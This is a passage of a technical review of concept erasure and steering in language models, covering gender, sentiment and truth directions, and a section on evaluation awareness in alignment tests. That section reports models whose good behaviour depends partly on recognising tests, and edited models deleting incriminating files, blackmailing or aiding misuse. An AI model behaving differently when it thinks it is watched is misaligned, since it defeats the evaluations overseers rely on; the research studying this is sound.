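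Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, because the effects of single neurons in the small GPT-2 added up to only 4.0, while the effect of all of them together was 112.3. However, an effect measured as a ratio can produce this pattern without any special interaction between neurons. Ten neurons that each double the ratio have individual effects of 1, which add up to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, which is an effect of 1,023. Vig and colleagues do report that their results hold for other measures of bias.

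These transfers are evidence of sufficiency, but they don't show that the same neurons encode the stereotype about nurses. The word "man" is male by definition, and the neurons that encode this may differ from those that link nurses with women.

In both the transfer and removal experiments, trained models carried gender information that affected their outputs even when the task didn't call for it. Rewriting gender changed the mood predictions even in the data where gender and mood were uncorrelated. The two sets of results can't be compared on where the models hold this information, because Belrose and colleagues edited only the last layer and Feder and colleagues retrained the whole model.

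### Hiring decisions and pronouns in newer models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether fixed models rely on race or gender in hiring decisions. They asked models such as Gemma-2 27B and Mistral-24B whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring women over men and Black candidates over White ones.

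Their edit is close to mean projection, but it moves hidden states to a neutral midpoint instead of zero. At each layer, they divided each coordinate of the difference in means by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. If b is halfway between the two group means along u, the edited state is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

After the edit, the difference in interview rates was typically below 1% and never above 2.5%. This is strong evidence that the models' unequal treatment depended on the erased directions, because the names were still in the résumés but now had little effect. The directions came from separate artificial scenarios, so they were not fitted to peculiarities of the résumés. The edit also left most other behaviour intact. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.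 In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

When Karvonen and Marks set the components to zero instead of the midpoint, some models, including Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. Zeroing a component can also cause a subtler problem, as an experiment on images shows. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) projected a gender direction out of layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The model had to classify the person in an ambiguous image as female or male.

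| Occupation | "Female" before | "Female" after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |

The paper takes these drops as evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. But the rate for pilots also fell, although it was already below 50%, so the edit seems to have pushed all answers toward "male". The smaller differences between occupations after the edit are better evidence of reliance. The model called nurses female 20 points more often than pilots before the edit, and equally often afterwards. All the rates are multiples of 5, which suggests small samples.

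There may be no single correct prediction once gender information has been erased from a model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun under each of ten models for various occupations, without further context. For the eleven occupations from accountant to cashier, the most likely pronoun is "she" in ten cases for Olmo-7B, "he" in ten for Olmo-13B, and "they" in ten for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A change in the share of "she" after erasure may therefore partly reflect a model's default pronoun.

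Comparing only "he" and "she" can also hide damage to the model. *GKnow* (2026) switched off the five neurons in an Olmo model that ranked highest for gendered predictions. Across prompts where a stereotype suggests a pronoun, the total number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130. Much of the effect was therefore on whether Olmo predicted a pronoun at all. Switching off only the neurons tied to stereotypes but not to words that are gendered by definition did not change the model's final predictions.

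## Truth and sentiment in generative models

Experiments on truth and sentiment in models that generate text often use a simpler edit than LEACE, called directional ablation. (Ablation means taking out part of a model to see what changes.) The experimenter finds one direction that separates true from false statements, or positive from negative ones, and removes every hidden state's component along it. If the direction r has length 1, the edit is

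x′ = x − (r·x) r.

INLP and mean projection also use this projection. The BERT experiments mostly edited one layer at a time, but *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) removes the same direction from every token at every layer so that later layers can't restore it.

Erasing a concept from all tokens also matters. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. Removing one direction from all tokens over a range of layers left at most 15% of this influence in each of 19 models. Removing it only from the answer, at one layer, left 16% to 88%, because part of the information had already reached later tokens.

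Directional ablation doesn't always erase the concept. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) infer from Belrose and colleagues' theorem about class means that, when a concept has two values, removing a single direction is certain to defeat linear probes only if that direction is the difference between the class means. Removing any other direction, such as one learned by a probe, leaves some linearly readable information behind. LEACE avoids this problem, and it leaves both class means at the overall average instead of at zero.

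Adding a steering vector, x′ = x + αr, shifts every hidden state by the same amount and removes no information. Suppose that true statements have a component of 3 along r and false ones a component of 1, that both are equally common, and that this component is uncorrelated with the other coordinates.

| Edit | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Steering with α = −2 | 1 | −1 |
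| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | 2 | 2 |

Steering makes a true statement look like a false one, but true and false statements remain 2 units apart, so the information about truth is still there. Steering can therefore give evidence of sufficiency but not of necessity. Directional ablation removes this difference, but it gives every statement a value lower than that of an ordinary false statement.

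### Removing sentiment

Sentiment is a clearer example of removal than truth. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built short film reviews from a template (for example, "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it") and used five methods to find a direction that separates positive reviews from negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction.

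The removal experiment used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method swaps components between positive and negative reviews along a direction, and learns the direction for which the swap most changes the model's next word.

The directions were tested on real film reviews with human sentiment labels. Each review was followed by "Review Sentiment:", and Pythia-2.8B's answer was whichever of "positive" and "negative" it gave the higher probability. The test used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It also measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong words before it turns scores into probabilities.

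| Edit | Accuracy lost (points) | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed from all tokens | 38 | 71% |
| Random directions removed from all tokens | under 1 | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction removed from commas only | 18 | 18% |
| Commas' hidden states replaced by the average comma's | 19 | 17% |

Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing (38 of 50 points), and removing it only from commas eliminated 36%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas account for nearly half of the effect. Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is only a quarter. The losses from separate removals need not add up to the total, so neither figure is a true breakdown. Removing the direction everywhere except at the commas would show how well the model performs with the direction at the commas alone.

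Removing one direction from the commas' hidden states did about as much damage as replacing those states entirely, so most of the information the model uses from the commas for this task probably lies along that direction.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered it from the words around it. Tigges and colleagues also tested this in stories about people who love or hate parties, holding the model's attention fixed and swapping in internal values from a story with the opposite sentiment. Swapping the values at the phrases before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and swapping only those at the commas lowered it by 37%. In a version with periods, swaps at the periods had 29% as much effect as swaps at the phrases before them. This figure rose to 115% when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. An eraser applied only to emotional words would miss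 the sentiment stored at punctuation.

The random-direction control makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the loss, although random edits are usually smaller. Using DAS may have made the loss larger, because DAS selects directions that affect the output. In Pythia-1.4B, switching the DAS component in one layer flipped 53.5% of the model's answers about real reviews, compared with 17.4% for the difference in means and 0.6% for a random direction. Removing the difference in means might therefore have caused a loss of much less than 38 points. But DAS learned its direction from a few template sentences, so its effect on real reviews is not just the result of overfitting to the test data.

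### Switching and amplifying truth

Marks and Tegmark switched the truth value in the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models instead of erasing it. They first used activation patching on false statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which becomes true if "Toronto" replaces "Chicago". At several positions, including the statement's last word and the punctuation mark after it, copying hidden states from the true version into the false one changed the model's true-or-false answer.

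They then fitted a direction θ on hidden states from this place, using plain statements on one topic. They scaled θ so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as judged by the probe. To test it, they gave the model statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and added θ to the false ones or subtracted it from the true ones. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the score is

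(D for false statements after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A score of 0 means that the edit had no effect. A score of 1 means that the edit made the model label false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true ones. For true statements, a score of 1 means that the edit made the model label them as false with the same confidence as it labels false ones.

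| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction carried over from cities to Spanish words, which is good evidence that it is not specific to one topic. It also came from statements without "TRUE" or "FALSE" after them, so it is unlikely to be just a direction for the answer word.

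The direction in the last row came from text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on that text were poor overall at telling true statements from false ones, but the direction still changed the 13B model's verdicts substantially. This may be because truth can correlate strongly with how probable a model finds the text. For the Spanish statements, the correlation is 0.95 in the 70B model. An edit can therefore change a model's verdicts about truth even when the direction does not encode truth.

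*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of experiment by the conclusions they support. A correlation test measures how well a direction predicts a concept, and a manipulation test strengthens or weakens the component along that direction. A termination test projects the direction out, and if performance drops, this is evidence that the direction is necessary. A recovery test removes the concept completely and then restores only the identified direction. If performance returns, this is evidence that the direction is sufficient.

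A recovery test requires complete removal. If the experimenter projects out r and then restores each hidden state's component along r, they get back the original hidden state, so performance returns regardless of what r encodes.

Zou and colleagues manipulated the representation of honesty in LLaMA-2 chat models and tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding an honesty vector raised the 13B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%, and computing a new vector for each input raised it to 54.0%. This shows that amplifying the representation can make answers more truthful, but not that the unedited model relies on it.

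A termination test on utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, shows why manipulation can't replace removal. A direction found by comparing prompts predicted utility well and could steer the model's text, but removing it did not noticeably lower accuracy. The direction from logistic regression predicted utility best, but strengthening or weakening it hardly changed the text. The difference in means did best across the correlation, manipulation and termination tests together.

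### Removing truth

Yu and colleagues removed truth directions from five Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals. They used gradient descent to train the directions, aiming to make the model say "Yes" to false statements when a direction was added and "No" to true ones when it was removed, without either edit affecting unrelated tasks.

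Removing one direction flipped at least 98.6% of the correct "Yes" answers in every model. On 200 unrelated prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged only 0.026 to 0.045, though training had rewarded low divergence.

Despite the near-perfect flip rates, this is weak evidence that the models need information about truth. A model that has lost this information should treat true and false statements alike, but Yu and colleagues measured the effect of removal only on true ones. They also trained the directions to produce the flips, and a direction that favors "Yes" would have met all three aims. Asking whether each statement is *false* would distinguish a direction for truth from one for "Yes", because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No". When the models could output any word, they occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions are not tied to two English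 words, but they could still encode agreement in general.

The number of directions is another problem. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another. They drew random mixtures of the five, and removing any one mixture flipped every answer, even though the removal left four directions at right angles to that mixture untouched. If all five encode truth, the model still had plenty of information about truth when it gave the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues also did not report a control with random directions.

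Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale that helps to explain such flips. They pair each statement x with a version x′ that has the opposite truth value. If a(x) and a(x′) are the components along some direction, m is their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then setting the component to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = 1 the component is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value of the opposite statement. In the earlier example the midpoint is 2, so setting the component to zero gives a dose of λ = −2 for true statements and λ = +2 for false ones. Every statement then looks more false than an ordinary false statement. This would flip the model's answers to all the true statements and none of the false ones. Yu and colleagues' edit may have done the same, and the models' answers to false statements would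 show whether it did.

Ahmad and colleagues switched truth values in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by editing one or two neurons in each. Giving these neurons the values they have for the opposite statement reduced the models' preference for the right verdict over the wrong one by 53% to 57%.

They also found that other parts of the model work against these neurons. For each of 81 later directions, they measured how much it contributes to the right verdict at each dose and fitted the line

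E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the edited neurons. For 52 of the directions γ was negative, so they opposed the neurons' signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. The verdict then partly recovers, and removal understates how much the model relied on the signal. (The proportion may not hold for the whole model, because Ahmad and colleagues picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood.)

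A model's truthfulness can also depend on directions that encode something other than truth. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) removed a direction for politically sensitive topics from four models. This ended the models' censorship on 32 test prompts, and three of the four then gave accurate answers. None of the control directions consistently reduced refusals. Those three models already encoded the facts, and the direction affected whether they stated them.

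Removing a direction can also stop a model from giving true answers without affecting a concept of truth. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) removed the direction of the correct answer's token on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The model still answered 17 correctly, compared with 113 when a random direction was removed instead. The paper treats this only as a check that the edit works.

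### What a truth direction may track

Researchers fit truth directions on statements labelled true or false, and in most of these datasets several other properties vary with the labels. Correlated concepts are a problem for every eraser, but truth is closely correlated with unusually many other properties.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track how probable the text is. Among statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text correlate at 0.85. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that completion makes the statement false. Across the negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63. A direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds can't be tracking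 probability alone.

Negation also distinguishes a representation of truth from one of association between two names, such as Paris and France. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements is opposite for plain and negated sentences, as it would be if the model represented association. In later layers the two directions rotate until they align.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Separating the two would require statements about popular misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA.

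The erased concept might also be what the model believes, rather than what is true. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes. To separate the two, an experimenter needs statements that the model gets wrong, with one set of labels for the facts and another for the model's usual answers. On facts that the model certainly knows, the two sets of labels would be the same.

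*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer model to show one possible reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising them helps the model predict what comes next. The small model first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn truth in this way, the direction that separates true from false may partly encode whether a text is reliable, which is not quite the same as whether a given statement is true.

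In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built two collections that separate truth from agreement with the user or the prompt. For the first, they asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with a made-up user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a sycophantic lie when the model switched to the user's answer. The control cases had the same user and question but a different suggested answer, and the model kept its original one. The labels depend on whether the model departs from its own earlier answer, so they don't simply mark which answers are correct.

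In the second collection, true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement goes against that instruction, so it is labelled as the lie.

### Whether truth directions carry over to new topics

Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic lies and pretended dishonesty. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

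The labels are reversed in the pretended dishonesty collection, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on it, and one that tracked agreement with the prompt would score near 1. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently. Probes trained on pretended dishonesty scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so they had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

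A probe trained on all the collections together did well on every one, so they all share at least one direction. Each type also has directions of its own. When Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the information that predicts one type of truth, new probes for that type did no better than chance. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own type, though some no longer worked on other types. A researcher who fits an eraser on one topic and finds no change on another could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use truth there.

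Training a model to be a chat assistant also changes how well directions carry over. Probes trained on all five types except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

These erasure results show what probes can read, but not how the model behaves. To test behaviour, Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model along their directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the probability ratio between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind. Directions specific to one type raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% larger. The shared direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods without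 being part of how the model produces true answers. Projecting it out while the model answers would be a more direct test, because steering along a direction can make answers worse even if the model uses that direction.

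## Recognition of being tested in alignment evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers run alignment evaluations to see whether it behaves harmfully when it has the opportunity. Many of these use honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model could, for example, secretly delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model behaves well, it may do the same in real use, or it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

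UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes evaluation awareness as models recognising an evaluation and changing their behaviour as a result. Researchers who study hidden states mostly use the term for the recognition alone. To test whether behaviour depends on it, they suppress the model's internal representation of "this is a test", as in concept erasure, then repeat the evaluation and check whether misbehaviour becomes more common. Counting how often the model mentions a test isn't enough, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

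### Subtracting a direction instead of erasing it

Most of these experiments subtract a vector, moving every hidden state by the same distance s against a direction v that points from "real use" toward "test". Like steering with a truth vector, this leaves the information in place. The edit makes a test look more like real use, so it is closer to value switching than to erasure.

The value of s determines how far it switches the value. Suppose hidden states have length 100, and their component along v averages 12 in tests and 4 in real conversations. Subtracting 8 lowers the test average to the real-conversation average. Subtracting 25 lowers it to −13, well below the real-conversation average. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where a dose of −1 gives a state the opposite value, this is a dose of −5.25.

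These numbers are invented, but 25 is a quarter of the hidden state's length, the strength Anthropic used for its model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic chose its strengths mainly by how much steering a model could take before its output became garbled, not by the distance between tests and real use. So the strengths alone don't show whether an edit stopped short of "real use" or went past it.

Value switching suits the question because a developer wants to know what a model does when it takes a situation to be real, although "real use" is not quite the opposite of "test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker at a rate that depends strongly on whether a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced how often it produced the marker to close to zero on every dataset.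 Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering vectors worked less well than prompts.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes such an experiment in detail. The researchers used 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few directions from a very large set. Researchers label each feature after the kind of text that activates it. Four of the ten became more active on misalignment tests as training progressed, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six through less systematic searches, and their labels included "living in a simulation or dream".

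Each of the remaining four vectors was the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the Assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as talking with a user.

The main test had 100 honeypot prompts. The unedited model mentioned being in a test in more than 80% of its responses and never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the vectors made it mention tests significantly less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of responses. For most vectors the rate was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero, so many of these results are based on only a few responses.

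As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features of the same length as the selected ones. These reduced mentions of testing less than the selected features did, and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the selected features did more than cause general damage to the model. It is weaker evidence about the four vectors from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic did not standardise their lengths.

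In the most striking example, from one of those four, the unedited model refused to delete files that incriminated it and did not mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. However, the edited model did not reason about the deletion, as the unedited model usually does when it misbehaves, and Anthropic accepts that the edit may have impaired its reasoning.

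A classifier also removed garbled transcripts before the analysis. This kept nonsense out of the counts but discarded the clearest signs of damage, and the remaining transcripts could still have milder damage.

The effect varied between evaluations. On 50 prompts that tested whether the model would sabotage research, the number of misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero. The unedited model had mentioned testing in every response to the sabotage prompts but in only 10% of those about financial crimes, so there was less recognition to suppress there.

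Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of the model from earlier in training, and subtracting the vectors raised misbehaviour more than it had in the final version. In some cases the rate exceeded that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypot prompts. The final version stayed below 11% whichever vector was subtracted. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

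Editing a direction can show that it is able to change behaviour, but not that it normally does. Anthropic therefore looked at 1,000 unedited responses from the earlier version. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave, so these features may play some part in its ordinary behaviour.

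### Later Claude models

Anthropic suspected that some of its training scenarios had encouraged Sonnet 4.5 to look for tests, so it trained Claude Opus 4.5 without anything resembling a honeypot. In that model's system card, Anthropic again subtracted both sparse-autoencoder features and differences between prompts, this time at the middle layer. For Claude Opus 4.6, it subtracted only differences between prompts, but at every layer. The controls for Opus 4.6 came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it.

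| Model and evaluation | Misbehaviour after subtraction | Misbehaviour with control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | from 0% to at most 8–9% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, automated audits | modest rise | smaller rise |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | slight rise with some vectors | no rise |
| Opus 4.5, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime | no change | – |
| Opus 4.6, automated audits | moderate rise with one of four vectors | much smaller change |
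| Opus 4.6, blackmail, research sabotage and framing | near zero | near zero |

In an automated audit, another model invents situations, talks to the model under test over many turns, and looks for misbehaviour. In Opus 4.6's audits, the vector for testing versus conversation was again the one that made a difference. With that vector edited, the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). It still misbehaved less often than the unedited Sonnet 4.5.

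*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, in which the model cooperated more with misuse but its deception and power-seeking changed little. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

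Anthropic offers two interpretations of the audit results for Opus 4.6. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. If the second interpretation is right, subtraction disables a check that the model would still make in deployment, so the edited model behaves worse than the deployed one would.

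Anthropic used LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology, to check whether the models were underperforming on purpose. Subtraction had no significant effect on either Opus model's score, so the edits left the models' knowledge of practical biology intact. But a model could keep that knowledge and still become worse at thinking through the consequences of its actions in a long scenario.

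### Unrelated vectors with similar effects

Steering with random features also raised misbehaviour somewhat in Opus 4.5's audits, and Anthropic says part of the total effect arose because steering pushed the model off-distribution. On the deception and sycophancy tests, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones, and some of the chosen vectors made the model behave better.

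*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary credited to Smith, reports a larger problem with the controls. In a replication, UK AISI researchers applied Anthropic's method to GLM-5, a model with public weights, in the blackmail scenario. One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or the top shelf. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward "bottom shelf", but when steered toward "top shelf" it often mentioned an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. The effect was about as large as that of a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness.

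General damage is a poor explanation for this, because it would not normally push behaviour in opposite directions. The book vector may overlap with directions that matter for recognising tests or for choosing to blackmail. Researchers could check for overlap with the evaluation direction by projecting that direction out of the book vector and steering with what is left. A few random vectors are not enough of a control. A vector for evaluation awareness should have a larger effect than nearly all of a large sample of unrelated vectors of the same length. The UK AISI researchers still believe Anthropic's experiments probably show real dependence on recognising tests, but they want more work before anyone relies on the results.

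The vectors may also carry information about harm, not just about tests. Anthropic thinks this is less likely for its own vectors, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. But when *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of the strategies from the Claude system cards on another model, Kimi-K2.5, only the vector for fictional versus real scenarios transferred, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. If harmful behaviour depended only on whether the model recognised a test, lowering awareness should have increased harm.

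Evaluation awareness may also overlap with sycophancy, the tendency to please people. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening sycophancy-related features in GPT-OSS-20b raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening scheming-related ones.

Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several models toward or away from test awareness and measured behaviours including compliance with harmful requests. The effects differed between models in both size and direction. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* examined the narrower belief that a program rather than a person will grade the answer. Steering toward this belief was associated with less agreeable and more Machiavellian answers to personality questions. An average effect of zero could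 therefore be the result of changes in opposite directions.

### Recognition that survives the edit

If misbehaviour doesn't rise after subtraction, the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or it may still recognise the test. Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 still recognised the test in a blackmail scenario where misbehaviour had stayed near zero. It applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes hidden states in words, to 50 random tokens from each response. Subtraction nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing, but the oracle's descriptions still indicated awareness of being tested in a fairly high share of responses. The null result is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 would refuse to blackmail anyone if it believed the situation was real.

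The oracle probably overstates how much recognition remained, because one description mentioning a test was enough to count the whole response. If 2% of its descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, independently of one another, then with 50 descriptions per response it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of responses from a model with no awareness of being tested. The fall in the share of flagged responses after subtraction is therefore more informative than the share that remained.

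A model's own words are an even poorer guide to whether an edit worked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found a direction in each by comparing 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, a random test prompt scored as more test-like along this direction than a random real conversation over 70% of the time. But across 1,000 test prompts, the rank correlation between this score and how clearly the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with random directions.

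At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, test prompts scored as less test-like than real conversations along the direction. Subtracting the direction at those layers could make a test look more like a test. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models by adding or subtracting the direction. Steering toward "evaluation" made the models mention tests more, but steering toward "real user" did not reliably make them mention tests less, because they rarely mentioned them to begin with. At some strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

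General damage to the model can also hide an increase in misbehaviour. Blackmail and sabotage take several steps, and a model with impaired reasoning may fail to complete them even if it has become more inclined to attempt them. Testing the model on equally long but harmless tasks would show whether this had happened, but a multiple-choice biology test can't.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another null result, in which suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise the self-preservation scores of either model tested. The paper describes the edit as ablating a direction, but it was probably subtraction, because the paper also reports an "inverse" edit meant to increase awareness, and erasure has no inverse. The paper measured awareness by counting phrases such as "this is a test", so the models may still have recognised the test without mentioning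 it.

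## Erasure estimates checked against rewritten texts

Most of the experiments so far had no independent measure of how much a concept affects a model's output, so nobody could check whether erasure's estimates were correct. Rewritten texts can provide that measure. When two versions of a text differ only in one concept, researchers can compare erasure's estimate with the change in the model's output between them. Feder and colleagues did this for CausaLM with template sentences, and two later benchmarks use longer and more varied texts. Erasure did poorly on both benchmarks, partly because rewriting a text and erasing a concept are different interventions.

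### How the scoring works

Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that a classifier gives its possible answers for a text x, and let x′ be the version with the concept changed. The reference effect is

R = f(x′) − f(x).

For the erasure estimate, the experimenter runs the original text with and without an eraser r:

E = f_r(x) − f(x).

The error is the average distance between the two over n pairs of texts:

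error = (1/n) Σ Dist(Rᵢ, Eᵢ).

Both benchmarks use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, and is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The length difference compares only their sizes. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and size.

Suppose a classifier gives a review an 80% chance of being positive and a 20% chance of being negative. Rewriting the review changes these to 30% and 70%, so R = (−0.5, 0.5). Erasure changes them to 60% and 40%, so E = (−0.2, 0.2). The cosine distance is 0, but the length difference and the Euclidean distance are both 0.42, because the estimate is too small.

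### Human-edited restaurant reviews

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to change what a review implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise, leaving everything else alone. The target was positive, negative or "unknown", meaning that the review no longer expressed an opinion on that aspect. In the paper's invented example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", one edit makes the lobster terrible and another leaves it out. Five workers then labelled each text, and the majority label matched the target in 99% of the edits.

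The finished dataset has 15,089 texts. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT and three other models to predict a review's star rating, using only one version of each training review so that the models could not learn the effects of the edits directly. They then compared INLP and CausaLM, which retrains BERT to forget a concept, with five other methods:

- Label matching finds another real review with the same four aspect labels as the rewritten one, and uses the model's output for that review.
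- Average difference compares the model's average outputs for reviews with the old and new values.
- S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the four labels, then changes one label.
- TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to small movements along a concept direction.
- ConceptSHAP divides the credit for the model's predictions among the concepts.

The table shows the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better.

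| Method | Cosine distance | Length difference | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Label matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Average difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that most of the methods can't beat label matching, their simple baseline. INLP tied with label matching on direction but did worse than random guessing on size. Even the result for direction depends on the model and the task. INLP's cosine distance was 0.58 for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but 1.00 for GPT-2, no better than chance. For BERT, the distance rose to 0.69 with three rating classes and 0.79 with two, and label matching did better both times.

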